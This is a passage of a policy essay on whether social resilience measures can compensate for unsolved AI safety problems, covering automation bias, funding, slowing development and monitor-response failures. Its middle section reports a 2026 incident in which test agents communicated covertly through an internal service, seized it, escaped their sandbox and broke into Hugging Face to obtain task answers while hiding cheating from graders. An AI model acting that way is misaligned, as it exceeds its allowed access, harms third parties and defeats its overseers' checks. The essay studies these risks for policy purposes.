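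The Indian result supports Bengio and colleagues' warning that the value of such measures varies with language, geography and income. A government can't assume that a course that worked in Ohio will work in Uttar Pradesh, or that a test using headlines predicts what someone will do when a scammer phones with a cloned voice and asks for money.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust such a system without enough scrutiny, makes this safeguard less reliable. The bias affects experts as well as the data labellers in the experiment described earlier. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct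 category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group missed more than half of the cases where they were most needed. The exact figures may not apply to a hospital, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and the machine's suggestions were wrong much more often than a good product's would be. Rarer errors could easily make the problem worse, because a doctor who has agreed with the machine 500 times in a row has little reason to look hard at the next scan.

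A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is not an independent layer of protection. A hospital could make the review more independent by having doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's suggestion. That would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a busy hospital would presumably be tempted to skip it.

### Small sums and few trials

The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that most resilience measures for AI are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. Its examples come largely from older threats. Quarantine and offline backups have a long record, but it comes from outbreaks and attacks that did not involve AI, and these may have been slower or fewer at a time than AI-enabled ones would be.

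Researchers have begun to measure preparedness. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a society's capacities, such as its short-term ability to cope with a shock and its longer-term ability to adjust. This can reveal obvious gaps before a disaster, but it relies on a theory about which capacities matter. Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence, because people can be confident but wrong about how prepared their country is. Bengio and colleagues reproduce one in which 409 people from 57 countries said how ready they thought their country was for attacks on critical infrastructure.

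Some measures can be tested in proper trials. A government with money to improve backups at 200 hospitals could choose at random which 100 get help first, then run the same practice attack on all 200 and compare how long the two groups take to restore their records. The government wouldn't have to wait for a real disaster to measure the effect, and every hospital would eventually get the money.

Funding for this kind of work is small compared with investment in AI. Bengio and colleagues list $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy and other community programmes, $10 million from Anthropic for research on economic effects, a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and up to £4 million in grants from AISI. These total roughly $67 million, or about 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, has pledges of $500 billion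 over four years.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has made a much larger pledge of $25 billion to several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience. If a tenth of that went to resilience, that share would be nearly 40 times all the other sums combined, but the pledge as described includes no breakdown by cause.

The comparison is also a little unfair, because much of the spending that makes a society resilient isn't labelled as AI spending. Hospitals pay for backups and governments pay for disease surveillance regardless of AI. The right amount to spend depends on how much harm it would prevent, not on the price of data centres. Still, nobody can say what that amount is without trials, which would cost very little.

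### Who pays for the protection

Developers pay to improve their own filters, but the cost of protections in wider society falls on DNA suppliers, hospitals, schools and anyone who has to check whether a phone call is real. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $200,000 a year on installing software fixes faster, together they would spend $200 million a year guarding against a threat that they did little to create.

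Some of this spending would be worthwhile even without AI agents. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and a hospital with old, unpatched software was in danger long before AI agents could find it. It is reasonable to expect a hospital to maintain basic security, but less reasonable to expect it to keep paying for stronger defences because the AI industry keeps selling tools that are better at breaking through them.

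The benefits of these protections are spread widely, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. A DNA supplier that screens carefully protects the whole world but may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers have little incentive to fund resilience either. Bengio and colleagues describe ways for governments to change these incentives, such as tax credits, public purchasing, liability and insurance. An insurer, for example, could charge a hospital less if it regularly practised restoring its backups. Governments could also press developers to give defenders early or discounted access to new models. This would cost a developer far less than it would cost each hospital to find its own flaws without help.

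These choices determine who is left unprotected as well as who pays. A wealthy private hospital can hire a security team and install security fixes overnight. The health system in New Mexico treats a large share of the state's uninsured patients, and it has to defend its network with money it could otherwise spend on their care.

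## Can social measures make up for unsolved technical problems?

A hospital that has to pay for stronger defences could reasonably ask why AI developers don't make their products safe instead. A common answer is that nobody knows how to, so society has to protect itself. That sounds like a single step, but the argument behind it needs four premises:

1. Technical safeguards have major limits.
2. Developers won't remove those limits in time to prevent serious harm.
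3. Social measures, such as laws, audits, DNA screening and hospital backups, reduce the harm that safeguards let through.
4. They do so better, for the same money and effort, than the alternatives, which include better safeguards and slower AI development.

If all four are true, society should rely on social measures more than it does now.

Experts nearly always find a way past a model's safeguards, which is strong evidence for the first premise but doesn't establish the other three. Developers have already made some safeguards much harder to break, so a filter that fails this year may hold next year. A filter's failure also isn't evidence that DNA screening works. Screening needs its own tests, and researchers have properly tested few of the measures meant to make society more resilient.

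The fourth premise requires a comparison. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts at some kind of harm. A filter misses 20% of them, and a later check, such as DNA screening, misses half of those that reach it. If the two fail independently, 100 attempts succeed, and halving either miss rate would prevent 50 of them. With a filter that misses 40%, 200 attempts succeed, and halving either miss rate would prevent 100. A weaker filter is therefore a reason to spend more on one of the two measures, but which one depends on which miss rate is cheaper to halve.

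Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a better reason for choosing social measures: resilience is the most neglected part of the response to AI. Neglected work often has easy improvements left. But this reason would be just as good if filters were excellent, so it doesn't depend on the first premise.

### AI systems that get through the outer defences

The filter example assumes that an attacker who beats the filter finds the next check as hard as anyone else would. Yoshua Bengio thinks defences of this kind will eventually fail against a capable AI system with its own goals. Speaking for himself at a United Nations meeting in September 2026, he said it was "almost certain" that some AI systems would get through society's defences if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment. According to a Manila Times report, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he reasons that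 serious risk arises when an AI system has a goal people didn't intend, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to act.

Alignment is meant to remove an AI system's bad goal, while resilience measures mostly change the system's surroundings, for example by dividing a hospital's network so that an intruder can't reach all of it. Bengio worries that because AI systems keep getting more capable, surroundings that restricted them enough last year may not do so this year. He considers cyber security and human monitoring necessary but doesn't think they can be the only safeguards.

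He also points out that an AI system doesn't have to defeat a security system if it can persuade a person to help. A DNA supplier's staff may ask a customer to explain a suspicious order. An AI agent could invent a plausible research project to explain it and patiently answer every follow-up question. Better screening software wouldn't help much if the employee believed the story.

This is a serious objection to the third premise, though "almost certain" is one expert's forecast, not a calculation. Defenders will have capable AI too, and it might recognise the invented project. But if nobody has solved alignment, defenders can't fully trust their own AI either, so this reply weakens Bengio's argument less than it might seem to.

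Bengio still supports some social measures. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given the same month, he asked for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and incident reporting. He also wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. All of these measures put pressure on the developer, and the licences and safety demonstrations would apply before a dangerous system exists. Bengio thinks alignment is solvable, and his non-profit, LawZero, studies AI that doesn't act as an independent agent. He wants institutions to make companies solve the technical problem, rather than asking society to cope without a solution.

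### The attack on Hugging Face

At the UN meeting, Bengio said that during the summer AI systems had already pursued goals nobody chose, often against instructions. The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in a technical report the following month.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied them with software.

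Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up, though, and began using the software service to leave each other messages about the tasks. Agents had first done this during training in May, when one left a note asking others to upload a file it couldn't find. Of the tasks they discussed during the tests, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

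On 26 June, agents took control of the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI then discovered how much control the agents had gained, took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't realise that the agents were working together, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

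A day later, agents got onto the internet and then exploited another unknown flaw in the software service. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its systems using login details they found exposed online. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

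Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after a new internal alert. It told Hugging Face, stopped the tests and made a public disclosure a day later.

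The sandbox failed partly because it relied too heavily on one service, and agents that found flaws in that service could get around the other barriers. OpenAI now says that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and it is adding barriers that don't depend on each other. A deeper cause was that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for using prohibited tools, and both habits grew as training went on. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and it is a good example of the alignment problem Bengio has in mind.

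But the unsolved problem explains only part of what happened, because OpenAI already had safeguards that it wasn't using in the test. Later, adding the software and instructions that surround its commercial coding agent cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of what it had been. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the product. Still, a monitor that only alerted staff would not have spoiled the test. OpenAI is now extending such monitoring to its training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign.

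The human response was weaker than the monitoring tool. The alert of 27 June was correct, but OpenAI didn't finally stop the test until more than three weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so they were not well placed to judge the decision to let the test continue. California's reporting law didn't cover the break-in.

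The incident supports Bengio's view that capable agents can get through technical barriers, but it supports his view of society's defences less clearly. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, as a resilient organisation should. The agents also had a narrow aim and weren't especially careful to hide. They tried to conceal their cheating from the software that graded them, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

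In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI, but Amodei adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

### If somebody solved alignment

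David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that competition would push companies towards dangerous choices even if researchers found a way to make AI systems reliably do what their developers want. Safety slows companies down. People may need weeks to discuss a result and agree on the next step, while an AI system acting alone could move on in milliseconds. A company that waits for its staff would fall far behind one that doesn't.

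The benefits of caution also go mostly to other people. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths. For the developer, however, a one in a million chance of dying is a small risk to take for a billion dollars.

Partial success could even make things worse for a while. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley". For example, hardly anyone would buy a coding agent that destroys a customer's files in one job out of ten. If researchers reduce that to one job in 10,000, the agent may sell well, and after 10 million jobs it will have destroyed the files of 1,000 customers. The agent is a thousand times safer per job but does much more damage in total, because people now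 use it. Another large improvement would reduce the damage again, but the developer may sell the agent before then.

Alignment also does not settle whose wishes a system follows. Krueger thinks that if it obeys its developer, a few people could gain extreme power, and if it obeys every user, many of them may use it to exploit legal loopholes that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Guest and colleagues propose licences that let a regulator block a release, outside audits of a system's alignment, and better preparation for misuse. They still think alignment work is extremely valuable and that institutions can control its side effects.

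Krueger's argument supports institutions more strongly than the weakness of today's filters does, because it would apply even if the filters were perfect. It also means that Bengio's technical solution, if it comes, will not be enough by itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave a related warning that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the two want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

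### Slowing down

The second premise is that developers won't fix their safeguards in time. How much time they have depends on how fast AI improves, so a third possible conclusion is that society should slow AI down. Krueger goes furthest, saying people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask it to slow development immediately.

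Amodei signed the letter and went further in September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and try to prevent it. He believes that even an extra year or two devoted to alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

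In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up large benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

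The waiting period would matter more as AI took over more of the work. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the last one. It can build about three a year, or fewer than two if it has to wait 90 days each time. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the company could build twelve a year without the rule but only three with it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules while start-ups can't, and that the rules would not suit the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue at one that brings in $10 million. This is a good objection to rules that treat every developer alike. A revenue threshold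 like those in the state laws would answer much of it, but would also exempt some small models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

Sacks doesn't object to companies slowing down by themselves. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks product liability should discipline them and opposes a government approval system for models. Bengio says the companies could slow down now if they chose, but warns against counting on it. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, which no company could pay for. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and says following the rules should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

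Some critics don't trust Amodei to decide how fast AI should advance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". Both criticisms are reasons to have the government set the pace instead of the companies, but so far it hasn't. VandeHei and Allen note that no new law had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

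### When one measure needs another

Either a filter or DNA screening can stop an attack on its own, so improving one can partly make up for weakness in the other. Many other measures work only in combination.

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous incidents with AI agents, but staff stop the agents in only 10% of the cases it flags. The company then stops 9% of incidents. A monitor that flags 99% would raise this to only 9.9%, while a rule that got staff to act on 90% of alerts would raise it to 81%. If another company's staff respond to every alert but its monitor catches only 5% of incidents, no rule about responding could get that company above 5%. In both cases, people who want to reduce harm have to fix the weaker part, because improving the other part can't make up for it.

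OpenAI's failure to stop the test in June is an example of the first problem. Safeguards need someone with the duty and the authority to use them. Someone also has to check that the safeguards are on, as Anthropic learned when its filters failed to cover its contractors.

Reporting duties depend just as much on technology. OpenAI could not have told anyone on 13 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because it didn't find out until a week later. Shortening a state's reporting deadline from 15 days to one hour would not have produced a report that day. With better monitoring, OpenAI would have had something to report, but whether the state heard about it would have depended on whether the law required a report.

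An audit also can't be better than the tests behind it. Illinois's auditors will be able to confirm that a developer ran a test it had promised, but a passing result may still be misleading if the model recognised the test. Weak tests also limit what a 60- to 90-day wait can achieve, since evaluators need tests that can find a serious fault within that time.

Better tests won't help outsiders if the company doesn't disclose an embarrassing result. Amodei therefore thinks evaluators with employee-like access are the key to checking any promise to slow down.

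### Phishing and loss of control

How far social measures can make up for unsolved technical problems depends on the harm. With phishing, a model often can't tell an honest email from a criminal's, so better alignment would help only a little. The recipient's defences can help much more, even if they are imperfect. If an email provider's scanner misses 1% of 10 million phishing messages, 100,000 get through. That is bad for the recipients, but the provider can use the messages they report to improve the scanner, and victims can change their passwords and sometimes get their money back.

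With loss of control, the AI system itself is the attacker, so what it is trying to do matters much more than whether it knows who is using it. If Bengio is right, a capable enough system will get past the outer defences or talk someone into opening them. Society may also not get the chance to learn from thousands of failures, because a single bad one could be irreversible. Most of the protection then has to come from alignment, reliable containment and, while those are lacking, a slower pace of development. The social measures that help most are those that affect developers early, such as licences, evaluators inside the company and a rule about who must stop a test when the alarm goes off. Offline backups might limit the damage from a swarm like the one in July, but they would be unreliable against a system that could also persuade the people who look after them.

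Biological weapons need another balance between technical and social measures. A person supplies the bad intention, as in phishing, and still needs materials that society can control. But society can't tolerate thousands of attacks while it learns how to improve DNA screening. It therefore makes sense both to screen DNA orders and to block some requests about viruses that a developer would allow if the worst outcome were a stolen password.
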